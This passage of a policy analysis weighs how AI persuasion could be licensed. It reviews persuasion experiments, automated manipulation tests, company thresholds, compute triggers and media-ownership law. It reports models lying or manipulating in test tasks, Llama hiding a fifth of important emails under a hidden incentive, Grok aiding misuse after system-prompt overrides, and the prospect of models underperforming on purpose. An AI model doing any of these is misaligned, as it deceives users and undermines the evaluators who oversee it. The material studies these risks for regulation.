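Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

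The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be the most persuasive, and sent the participant that reply. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method complicates licensing because someone could add it to an approved model without changing the model's parameters.

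Prompting a model to use facts and evidence produced a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply asking it to be persuasive. Across the prompts, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Chen and colleagues found no such overall benefit from the facts-and-evidence prompt, so its effect may depend on the model.

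Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the share for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use information. False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, though. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive.

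A persuasion trigger would therefore discourage true claims as well as false ones. If false claims are the main worry, an accuracy rule would address them more directly.

Experiments with 2026 models suggest that the quantity of information still matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader. One group, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

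The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A regulator could make similar limits on a chatbot's political replies a condition of its licence. Compliance would be easy to check, but the limits would annoy people who wanted a full answer.

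### Elections and political action

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and asked them how they would vote if the election were held that day.

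Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Kamala Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding difference for Donald Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada and Poland, the differences were between about 6 and 10 points. These figures compare two opposing chatbots, with no neutral group, so they can overstate the effect of one chatbot alone. Support for Harris rose by only 2.1 points after people talked to the pro-Harris chatbot.

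In Canada, facts also made the chatbot more persuasive for at least one candidate. The chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points with its normal instructions and by 2.5 points when it had to avoid facts and evidence.

All of these results are stated intentions, and none of the researchers observed how people voted. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, so a real campaign might produce a different result. The participants did not hear from the other side's chatbot, as real voters might. If two rival parties had equally good chatbots and reached the same voters, their efforts could largely cancel out. Licensing would be more useful if only one side had access, or if a developer decided which positions its model would argue.

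Researchers have used petitions to measure something closer to real political behaviour. In experiments with 14,779 British adults, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). In the second experiment, a conversation with an AI model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

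The models and prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05, close to zero. Providing information about the issue was one of the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The chatbots mostly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the cause, but got signatures mainly from those who already did.

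A licence based on opinion scores could therefore miss a system that is good at getting supporters to act. The evidence is not conclusive, because all eight strategies worked about equally well on signatures, and differences that small are hard to correlate with anything. Signing a petition is also much easier than voting.

### How long the effect lasts

Most of these experiments measure opinion within minutes of the conversation, when the effect is probably at its largest. In the 2025 experiments on the levers of persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. About a third remained after more than a month in the election experiments, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats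 felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat, but most of the change had gone within a week.

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert humans. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants telling researchers what they want to hear, but about six-sevenths of AI's measured effect had disappeared.

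A regulator could base its threshold on opinion a month after the conversation, which is closer to what matters in most elections. The effects would be less than half as large, so the regulator would need many more participants to tell two models apart, and the company would wait at least another month for a decision. The decay is less reassuring when a campaign can choose its timing, since the effect of a conversation on the eve of an election only has to last a day.

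### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments are paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do otherwise. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

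For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version of the chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

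The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers calculated that the open conversation would have changed the result of a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign would have changed it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

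One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Lack of exposure is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068. A typical hidden attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

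Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they did not send significantly fewer messages during the experiment. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would be easier to catch and might lose more of them.

Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that this was a restrained attempt on one issue. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a determined company could also train it to persuade. Even a very small effect could decide a close election. However, Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue.

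The two models in the hidden campaign, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were very persuasive in a standard survey experiment on the same subject, with effects of 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Both would have scored high on a licensing test, but those scores would have been a poor guide to what the models did as everyday assistants. For a general-purpose chatbot, a regulator would also need to know how often political arguments reach users and how many users it has. The standard test is a better match for a campaign's own chatbot, which contacts voters to talk about politics, though those voters, unlike participants in the experiment, would not be paid to stay until the end.

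## Automated persuasion tests and the thresholds built on them

An experiment with thousands of voters is too slow and expensive to repeat whenever a company updates its chatbot. It also cannot cover some of the persuasion that regulators worry about most, such as fraud, because no ethics committee would let researchers defraud participants. Automated tests replace the participants with AI models, so a regulator could give every company's model identical tasks and repeat them after each update. Some developers already cite such tests when they release a model, but the tests give conflicting results about which models are persuasive.

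### How one model tests another

In most automated tests, the model being tested receives a goal and tries to talk a second model, the listener, into something. A fixed rule or a third model, the judge, then scores the conversation. A few tests have no listener, and the judge rates a text the tested model wrote.

OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are two well-known examples. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who asks for donations. In the version that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, the listener has $100 and can give away any amount of it during a conversation of up to ten rounds. The score is the average donation over 250 attempts, so a score of $20 could mean that the listener gave $20 every time, or gave all $100 in one conversation out of five and nothing in the rest.

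In MakeMeSay, the model gets a secret codeword and tries to get the listener to say it. If the codeword were "umbrella", the model might talk about a wet holiday. The model wins if the listener says the word before the model does and afterwards cannot identify it as the codeword. The score is the share of games the model wins.

Neither game is about politics, yet MakeMeSay is the only test of harmful manipulation in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Before safeguards, Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small Grok model, and the older Grok 4 won 13%. xAI reasoned that a model doing badly at such a simple game is unlikely to pose a significant risk of advanced persuasion. But Grok 4's score was a poor guide to how well it could argue about politics, since it was more persuasive than a campaign video when it argued about immigration with real people in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

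### Nine tests, fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests and ran them all on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the simulated listener and GPT-4o as the judge in tests that needed them, so that every model faced the same listener and judge.

| Test | Type | What the model must do | Correlation with general capability |
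|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Rational | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Rational | Justify choosing one debate argument over another | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Rational | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Rational | Make a human's text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Rational | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.50 |
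| MakeMeSay | Manipulative | Make the listener say a codeword | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Manipulative | Make the listener donate money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Manipulative | Make the listener believe a false fact | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Manipulative | Win two other models over to a wrong answer | Not calculated |

Since one test counts dollars and another counts wins, the researchers compared the order in which each test ranked the models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for n models without ties is:

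rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation between two tests equals 1 if they rank the models identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. If it is near 0, knowing one ranking is almost no help in predicting the other.

Suppose one test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, and another ranks them B, D, C, A, E. Model A moves three places, B one and D two, so the squared differences sum to 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. The rank correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3, even though the best model on the first test came second to last on the other.

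The average correlation across the eight reliable tests was 0.25. Seven different models ranked first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on two tests and last on another.

The researchers left Mislead Debate out of the average of 0.25 because its results were too inconsistent. A limit they had set on message length seems to have caused much of the problem. When they removed it, the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the old one, so a setting that few legislators would think to specify had changed the result almost completely.

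Random noise explains little of the disagreement among the other eight tests. Each test gave consistent results across two halves of its items, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29. The choice of models adds more uncertainty, with an interval for the average correlation of 0.00 to 0.50.

The limited agreement between tests came mostly from the weaker models. Most tests put the smallest models near the bottom, and the average correlation between tests was 0.35 across the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines, but 0.00 across the five most advanced models. A licensing law would mainly target advanced models like these, and the choice of test could decide who needed a licence for them.

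The tests are also weak because the listener, GPT-4.1 mini, may not respond as a voter would. The researchers tried a Claude model as the listener on two tests and got fairly similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. In Reduce Meat, however, the rankings from a simulated person who was easy to persuade and one who was hard to persuade had a correlation of −0.30. A regulator would have to decide which kind of person to simulate.

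### Refusals and general capability

Dementaviciute and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to refusals. Their main results count a refused task as zero. When they excluded refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of the increase came from Claude Fable 5.1, which refused every game of MakeMeSay. Most of the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every time.

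Some models also avoid the task without openly refusing. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across models. Its low overall score therefore reflected its reluctance to mislead more than a lack of skill.

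The researchers measured general capability with one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of how well a model follows instructions. More capable models tended to score higher at rational persuasion. The ranking of models on Subjective Opinion was closer to their ranking by capability than to their ranking on any other persuasion test. More capable models scored lower on False Claim because they declined more often.

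Once the researchers removed the part of each ranking that general capability predicted, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.25 to 0.15. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to about zero, which means their rankings had been similar mainly because both reflected general capability.

Results on the five rational tests agreed moderately with one another, but results on the manipulative tests did not agree with them or with one another. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulative tests. With only eight tests, this pattern could be a coincidence.

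Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found even less agreement when they studied manipulation alone. They tested six models on 13,590 scenarios. In one task, the model sold a product to a scripted buyer who asked five factual questions, and the researchers counted the false or misleading answers. In another, it argued the false side of a debate before three AI jurors. When the instructions permitted manipulation, the average correlation across five tasks was 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least as a seller. Correlations based on six models are very uncertain, but these provide no evidence that some models are generally more manipulative than others.

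The circumstances that led models to manipulate also varied by task. As sellers, models misled buyers mainly when the product was defective. In a bargaining game, the most important factor was whether lying carried a penalty, although Llama 3.3 70B lied nearly as often when the penalty made lying a losing strategy.

A sixth task was closer to what an AI assistant might do for a voter. The model sorted a user's email under a hidden instruction suggesting that messages on a certain topic would count against its performance. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost nothing, even when the prompt allowed it to. Llama hid about a fifth of the important messages on that topic, even when the prompt told it not to let the topic affect its decisions. A regulator that tested only one set of instructions would miss differences like these.

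### Which score a licence should use

A licensing law would have to specify how to count refusals. Suppose model A refuses 80 of 100 manipulative tasks and succeeds at 18 of the other 20, while model B attempts all 100 and succeeds at 50. If the regulator counts refusals as failures, A scores 18% and B scores 50%. If the regulator excludes them, A scores 90% and B still scores 50%. With a threshold of 40%, only B would need a licence under the first rule, but both would under the second.

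Scoring refusals as zero rewards companies that build restraint into their models, but it would be easy to exploit. Current models rarely refuse to argue about ordinary politics, so a developer could greatly lower a model's score by training it to refuse prompts that resemble the test, with little effect on customers who use it for other work.

If the developer then released the model's weights, a campaign could download them and train away the refusals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards. Even without the weights, a customer may be able to weaken a model's refusals through the system prompt. In xAI's tests of Grok 4.20 as an agent, the model cooperated with misuse in 18% of cases, and in 32% when the testers overrode its system prompt.

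Excluding refusals would close this loophole, but it could inflate a model's score if the tasks the model accepts are the easier ones. It also leaves a model that refuses every task without a score, as happened with Claude Fable 5.1 on MakeMeSay.

The better way to measure ability is to test a version of the model from before its final safety training, as OpenAI and xAI have done. A regulator would need the legal power to demand that version and a way to check that the company had handed over the right one.

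The law could also treat hosted and open-weight models differently. For a model that runs only on the company's own servers, it could score refusals as zero, provided they held up when testers tried to get around them. For an open-weight model, it could use the ability score, because the developer cannot control what others do with it after release.

Neither rule would catch a model that accepted the task and argued badly on purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of validating the company's, and protect their criteria against gaming. A regulator could keep its topics and prompts secret and change them often. However, American courts expect clear standards from a scheme that licenses speech, and a company that failed a secret test would have good reason to complain. Publishing the threshold and the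 general method, but not the topics, might be an acceptable compromise.

### The thresholds in use

Google DeepMind has the most developed company threshold for manipulation. It added the threshold to its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in version 3.1, published in April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. The definition contains no number, and Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation is at an early stage.

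The company can release a model that reaches this level externally only after it adds safeguards and an internal body approves its safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind also recommends stronger protection against theft of the weights. An alert threshold below the critical level prompts a closer look at the model.

When the company judges the remaining risk, it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. That is reasonable for one company acting alone, but if a licensing authority applied the same reasoning to every developer, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

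Google DeepMind relies mainly on studies with human participants to decide whether a model has reached the level. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests with 610 participants. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but it did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro and came nowhere near the alert threshold.

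The company also ran an automated test, in which Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, both with and without instructions to persuade. The researchers saw no evidence that this made it more effective. A licensing authority that relied on the automated test alone would have judged the newer model more dangerous than the human study suggested.

No Google model in these published assessments has reached the manipulation level. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash had not reached that level or any other in the framework.

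The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers more companies. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. As Dementaviciute and colleagues note, it lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing. Each provider defines its own levels of acceptable risk, and if a model exceeds them, the provider must reduce the risk or keep the model off the market. Because the Code sets no common threshold for persuasion, two companies could comply with the Code and reach opposite decisions about equally persuasive models.

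OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set a persuasion threshold. It rated models on persuasion from "low" to "critical", and the company could not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards. OpenAI rated o1, its main reasoning model of 2024, as "medium". In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories, which it reserved for severe, measurable harms that would be sudden or irreversible. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

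That decision has some logic, because a gradual shift in public opinion is unlike a biological attack, and a company can ban a campaign's account without first measuring how persuasive the model is. But a ban on campaigning depends on OpenAI noticing the campaign, and it offers no protection if the company itself decides what its chatbot should argue. The change also shows how easily a company can drop a voluntary threshold, whereas removing a legal one would at least require a public decision.

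### Computing power as the trigger

A law could avoid persuasion tests by setting a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act already does this for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The main advantage is certainty, because a developer can estimate the number before training starts and nobody has to choose a topic, a prompt or a simulated listener. The number also does not depend on how an audience reacts to the model's output, which should make the trigger easier to defend under the First Amendment.

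Computing power is a poor measure of persuasiveness, however. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size. Their results suggest that producing the same gap by increasing computing power would take about 160 times as much. Dementaviciute and colleagues also cite an earlier study with human participants, in which larger models' advantage mostly disappeared after researchers accounted for simple factors such as staying on topic.

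Companies could game this trigger too. A developer could stop training just below the limit, use a large model's answers to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well, or let a small model do more computation before each reply. Still, staying below a computing limit usually means giving up some general ability, which customers will notice. A company gives up much less by teaching a model to refuse a few kinds of political prompt.

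A persuasion test is worth the extra work only if it gives a regulator information that computing power does not. Subjective Opinion, the automated test closest to political argument, had a correlation of 0.90 with general capability, so a licence based on it would mostly cover the most capable models. Regulators could identify many of the same models with less work by measuring computing power. The manipulative tests provide more information that is independent of general capability, but much of it is about which tasks a model refuses.

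In the EU approach, computing power helps determine which providers have duties, and those providers then assess manipulation. A licensing law could similarly keep costs manageable by reserving human experiments for the few models above a computing limit. But it would not cover a campaign that made a small open-weight model much more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B.

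## Measuring influence by audience size

Media regulators have usually judged a broadcaster's power over opinion by the size of its audience, without testing how persuasive its programmes are. German law still uses this approach. The FCC tried a more elaborate version in 2003, but a federal appeals court sent it back to the agency the following year. Audience figures cost less to collect than experiments with voters, and a company cannot lower them by training its model to refuse certain prompts. However, regulators designed these measures for media that show everyone the same thing, while chatbots give different users different responses.

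### Two thresholds in German law

Germany's 16 states regulate broadcasting jointly through the Interstate Media Treaty. A private broadcaster needs a licence unless its programme falls under section 54, which NLM's *Medienstaatsvertrag (MStV)* lists as the section on licence-free programmes. The exemption covers programmes that average fewer than 20,000 simultaneous users over six months, or that matter little to the formation of opinion. A student who livestreams political commentary to a few hundred people therefore doesn't need a licence.

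A second, much higher threshold applies to large companies. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 60 Sicherung der Meinungsvielfalt im Fernsehen* allows a company to run any number of national television channels unless they give it dominant power over opinion. The treaty presumes that a company has such power once its channels average 30% of the television audience over a year, or 25% if it also dominates a related media market. When Germany adopted this model, IRIS, a European legal newsletter, reported that the consequences could go as far as withdrawing permission to broadcast.

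Media Ownership Monitor's *Rechtliche Bestandsaufnahme* (2024) explains that section 60 also covers a company that reaches dominant power over opinion through its own growth. Antitrust law, by contrast, does not stop a company from growing by attracting more customers. The difference would matter for AI, since a chatbot can become a leading source of political information without its owner buying any competitors.

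A commission called KEK has applied the rule since 1997. Its chair, Gounalakis (2025), gives the 2024 audience shares in *Social Media, KI & Co*: 52.3% for the public channels, 21.5% for the RTL group, 14.2% for ProSiebenSat.1 and 12% for everyone else. The 30% rule applies only to private broadcasters, and none of those is close to it. RTL and ProSiebenSat.1 would reach 35.7% if they merged.

Measuring an audience is harder when a company also owns other media. In 2006 KEK rejected a merger between ProSiebenSat.1 and the newspaper publisher Axel Springer, which *The legal framework of the media industry in Germany* gives as a well-known example of KEK's work. ProSiebenSat.1 had only about 22% of viewers. KEK converted Springer's publications into television audience, counting each percentage point of the daily newspaper market as two-thirds of a point of viewers, and calculated a combined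 share equivalent to 42%. In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court ruled the rejection unlawful. An AI regulator that wanted to combine chatbot use with other media would need a similar conversion rate, and companies would have good reason to challenge it.

### Proposals to include AI

KEK itself found in its 2025 report that the rule's focus on television falls short in the digital age, according to Schmitz-Berndt (2025), in *KEK media concentration report documents new threats to diversity of opinion*. Germans aged 14 to 29 spend almost three times as long on social media video as on scheduled television. A company could therefore reach 30% of the television audience while most young people hardly saw its channels, and an online service could reach nearly all young people without coming under the rule.

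The states' broadcasting commission agreed in October 2025 that the law needed comprehensive reform. Rundfunkkommission's *Eckpunkte Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag (DMStV)* (2025) names generative AI among the technologies changing how people get information. An accompanying discussion paper, Rundfunkkommission's *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025), suggests bringing services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews under media law and extending the concentration rules well beyond television, with thresholds that combine revenue with reach or use. Before a company that exceeded these thresholds faced any restrictions, KEK would examine its case, including whether the company owned both content and the infrastructure that distributes it.

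In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for the state media authorities, Oster and Busch (2026) instead propose a separate legal category for AI search services, with duties to protect diversity of opinion. They argue that such services fit neither existing category well. A platform passes on other people's content and a publisher controls its own, but an AI search service generates its own answers without a human checking them.

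None of this is law yet. The state premiers agreed a draft treaty on 25 June 2026, but they left the reform of concentration law for later, according to Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026). The draft removes the words "in television" from the heading of section 60 and adds a public database of media ownership, but keeps the 30% threshold. The states plan to sign it by January 2027, and it would take effect in August 2027.

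### The FCC's Diversity Index

In 2003 the FCC wanted to relax its limits on owning newspapers, radio stations and television stations in the same area. It needed a way to tell which combinations would leave the public with too few independent sources of local news, so it created the Diversity Index. The FCC called the index "consumer-centric" and took its weights from a survey of where people got their news.

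Television received 33.8% of the total weight, radio 24.9%, daily newspapers 20.2%, weekly newspapers 8.6% and the internet 12.5%. Within each medium, the FCC divided the weight equally among the outlets in an area. It then added up each owner's shares, squared the totals and summed them:

owner's share = sum, over all media, of (weight of the medium × outlets owned ÷ outlets in the area)

Diversity Index = sum of the squares of all owners' shares

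New York had 23 television stations, so each counted for about 4.3% of television, or 1.45% of all media after weighting. ABC owned one of these stations, and its four radio stations together counted for another 1.67%. Its total was 3.12%, and squaring that added 9.7 points to New York's index. If one company had owned the television station and another the four radio stations, they would have added 4.9 points in total. Squaring makes the index rise when owners combine, and the increase is largest when both owners are large.

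The FCC used the index to estimate the effect of different mergers. In areas with five television stations, the average index was 911, and combining a newspaper with a television station raised it to 1,134. The FCC allowed that combination. It banned combinations across media in areas with three or fewer television stations and removed the limits on them in areas with nine or more.

In *Prometheus Radio Project vs. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the Third Circuit accepted that the FCC could regulate media ownership but found that it had not justified these limits. The court's main objection was to the equal shares. A television station run by Dutchess Community College counted for 1.5% of New York's media, while the New York Times Company, with its daily newspaper and a radio station, counted for 1.4%. The judges wrote that accepting this would require them to "abandon both logic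 and reality".

The FCC had argued that current audiences were a poor guide to future ones, because a station could easily change how much news it carried. The judges replied that the FCC had used current audiences to weight each medium, and had no evidence that stations often made such changes. The FCC also feared constitutional problems if officials had to decide which programmes were news. But its own survey had avoided this by asking people where they got their local news. An AI regulator could likewise ask people which chatbots they consult about politics, without having to classify the chatbots' answers.

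The court also objected that the FCC had counted the internet, but not cable television, as an independent source of local news. Most local news sites belonged to newspapers and television stations and repeated their reporting. Similarly, if a chatbot summarises a newspaper's article, counting both as separate sources exaggerates the diversity of what people read, although the chatbot may still influence readers by what it leaves out.

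The judges found the same flaw in the FCC's new limits on owning several local television or radio stations, as the Congressional Research Service (2005) reported. The rules never took effect. The judges in *Prometheus* objected that the FCC had failed to count audiences, so their ruling is not an argument against counting them. A licence based only on a persuasion score would have a similar weakness, because it would treat a model with a thousand users like one with a hundred million.

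### Reach multiplied by effect

Suppose System A has 1 million users and changes the minds of 10% of them about a policy, while System B has 100 million users and changes the minds of 2%. System B would change 2 million minds, compared with 100,000 for System A.

| | Users | Share who change their minds | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 million | 10% | 100,000 |
| System B | 100 million | 2% | 2 million |

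If the law required a licence for any system that changed the opinions of at least 5% of its users, only A would need one, although B changed the opinions of 20 times as many people. With a threshold of 50 million users, only B would need one. The law could instead set a threshold for the number of people persuaded, calculated by multiplying the number of users by the share persuaded, but the regulator would then need a reliable estimate of both.

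Even the product can mislead, because many users of a general-purpose chatbot may never discuss the policy with it, as happened in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment. Suppose that only 5% of B's users discuss the policy with it, and that 2% of those change their minds. B then moves 100,000 people, the same number as A if all of A's users discuss the policy. A better estimate would therefore be:

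people moved = users × share who discuss the issue × share of those who change their minds

The location of the users also matters, and a national total would not show it. If A belonged to a campaign and all its users lived in one closely contested state, it could affect the outcome of an election more than B, whose users might be spread over dozens of countries.

### How many people get news from chatbots

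In 2026, 10% of people surveyed worldwide had used an AI chatbot for news in the previous week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026). The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that about one-sixth of those under 35 had used a chatbot for news. But use did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States, according to Press Gazette (2026).

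Older media and social networks still reach far more people than chatbots do. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) gives their reach in the same survey as 54% for social media and video networks, 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps. These figures overlap because most people use more than one source, so they are not comparable with the German audience shares, which add up to 100%. Still, if all chatbots together reach only a tenth of people with news in a week, no single chatbot is likely to have close to 30% of the news audience.

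Germany's two thresholds would give opposite results if a legislator copied them for AI. A popular chatbot would easily exceed 20,000 simultaneous users and need a licence, but it would probably fall far short of the threshold for dominant power over opinion. The lower threshold is the closer model for AI licensing because it determines who needs a licence. But it would also cover many chatbots that people use mainly for homework or computer code, unless the law counted only political use.

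Political use of chatbots is hard to count, and survey questions about news use can miss some of it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a tax plan would help her family may not think of the answer as news. Broader questions produce much larger figures, such as the 60% of American adults in the July 2025 poll who used AI to find information of any kind. A regulator could get very different estimates of a chatbot's political reach by changing the wording of a survey.

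### What an audience means for a chatbot

A model developer may not know how many people read its model's output, whereas a television broadcaster knows roughly how many people watch its channel. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) describes how developers supply models to other companies, which build them into search engines, assistants and other products. Counting only the users of the developer's own app would miss the people who use these products, including some who never chose to consult a chatbot and simply saw an AI answer above their search results.

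German television law adds together the audiences of all the channels that one company controls. An AI law could similarly add up the users of every product that contains a given model. But someone who used three of those products would be counted three times unless the companies shared user data, and the total could combine products whose companies give the model different instructions. Counting each product separately would avoid both problems, but ten medium-sized products could then spread the same model's slant without any of them reaching the threshold.

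Audience figures are also less informative for a chatbot because its users do not all receive the same message. A regulator can watch a television programme and know what a million viewers saw. To learn what a million chatbot users read about immigration, it would need a sample of their conversations, which may be very private. Kuenzler and Schmid warn that models can give people answers that fit their existing preferences and can also nudge opinion towards particular parties. Two chatbots with the same number of users could therefore affect an election very differently.

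Suppose system B again moves 2 million people, but 1.2 million of them towards a policy and 800,000 away from it. The net change is 400,000. If the two groups were equal, the average opinion would not change, and an experiment that reported only the average would find no effect. Shifts are most likely to cancel out when a chatbot follows its users' own leanings, or when people use rival chatbots that lean in different directions. They are least likely to when one model answers most people's questions with the same slant for everyone. That is a reason to look at a company's market share as well as its number of users.

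An average change of zero would reassure someone worried about a company deciding an election, but would be less reassuring to someone worried about polarisation, since supporters and opponents of a policy might each have become more certain. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) notes that personalised answers could reinforce people's beliefs in this way, though they could also introduce people to a wider range of views. To distinguish between these outcomes, a regulator would have to measure changes separately for people who started on different sides.

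## China's filing system for AI that can sway public opinion

China already requires chatbot providers to seek official acceptance because their services may influence public opinion, but it sets no threshold for persuasiveness or audience size. Providers of generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials decide which services fit this description, and in practice it covers nearly every chatbot open to the public.

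### From online forums to chatbots

The phrase is several years older than ChatGPT. An early version appears in *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017), DigiChina's translation of rules for online news providers, which already needed a permit to publish news. Under the rules, officials were to decide how strictly to assess a new technology partly by its "social mobilization capacity".

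In 2018 the CAC extended the idea to ordinary internet services. The provisions, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), list forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos and live streaming, among other services. They also cover any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could incite them "to engage in specific activities". This could arguably include a shopping app with a busy comments page.

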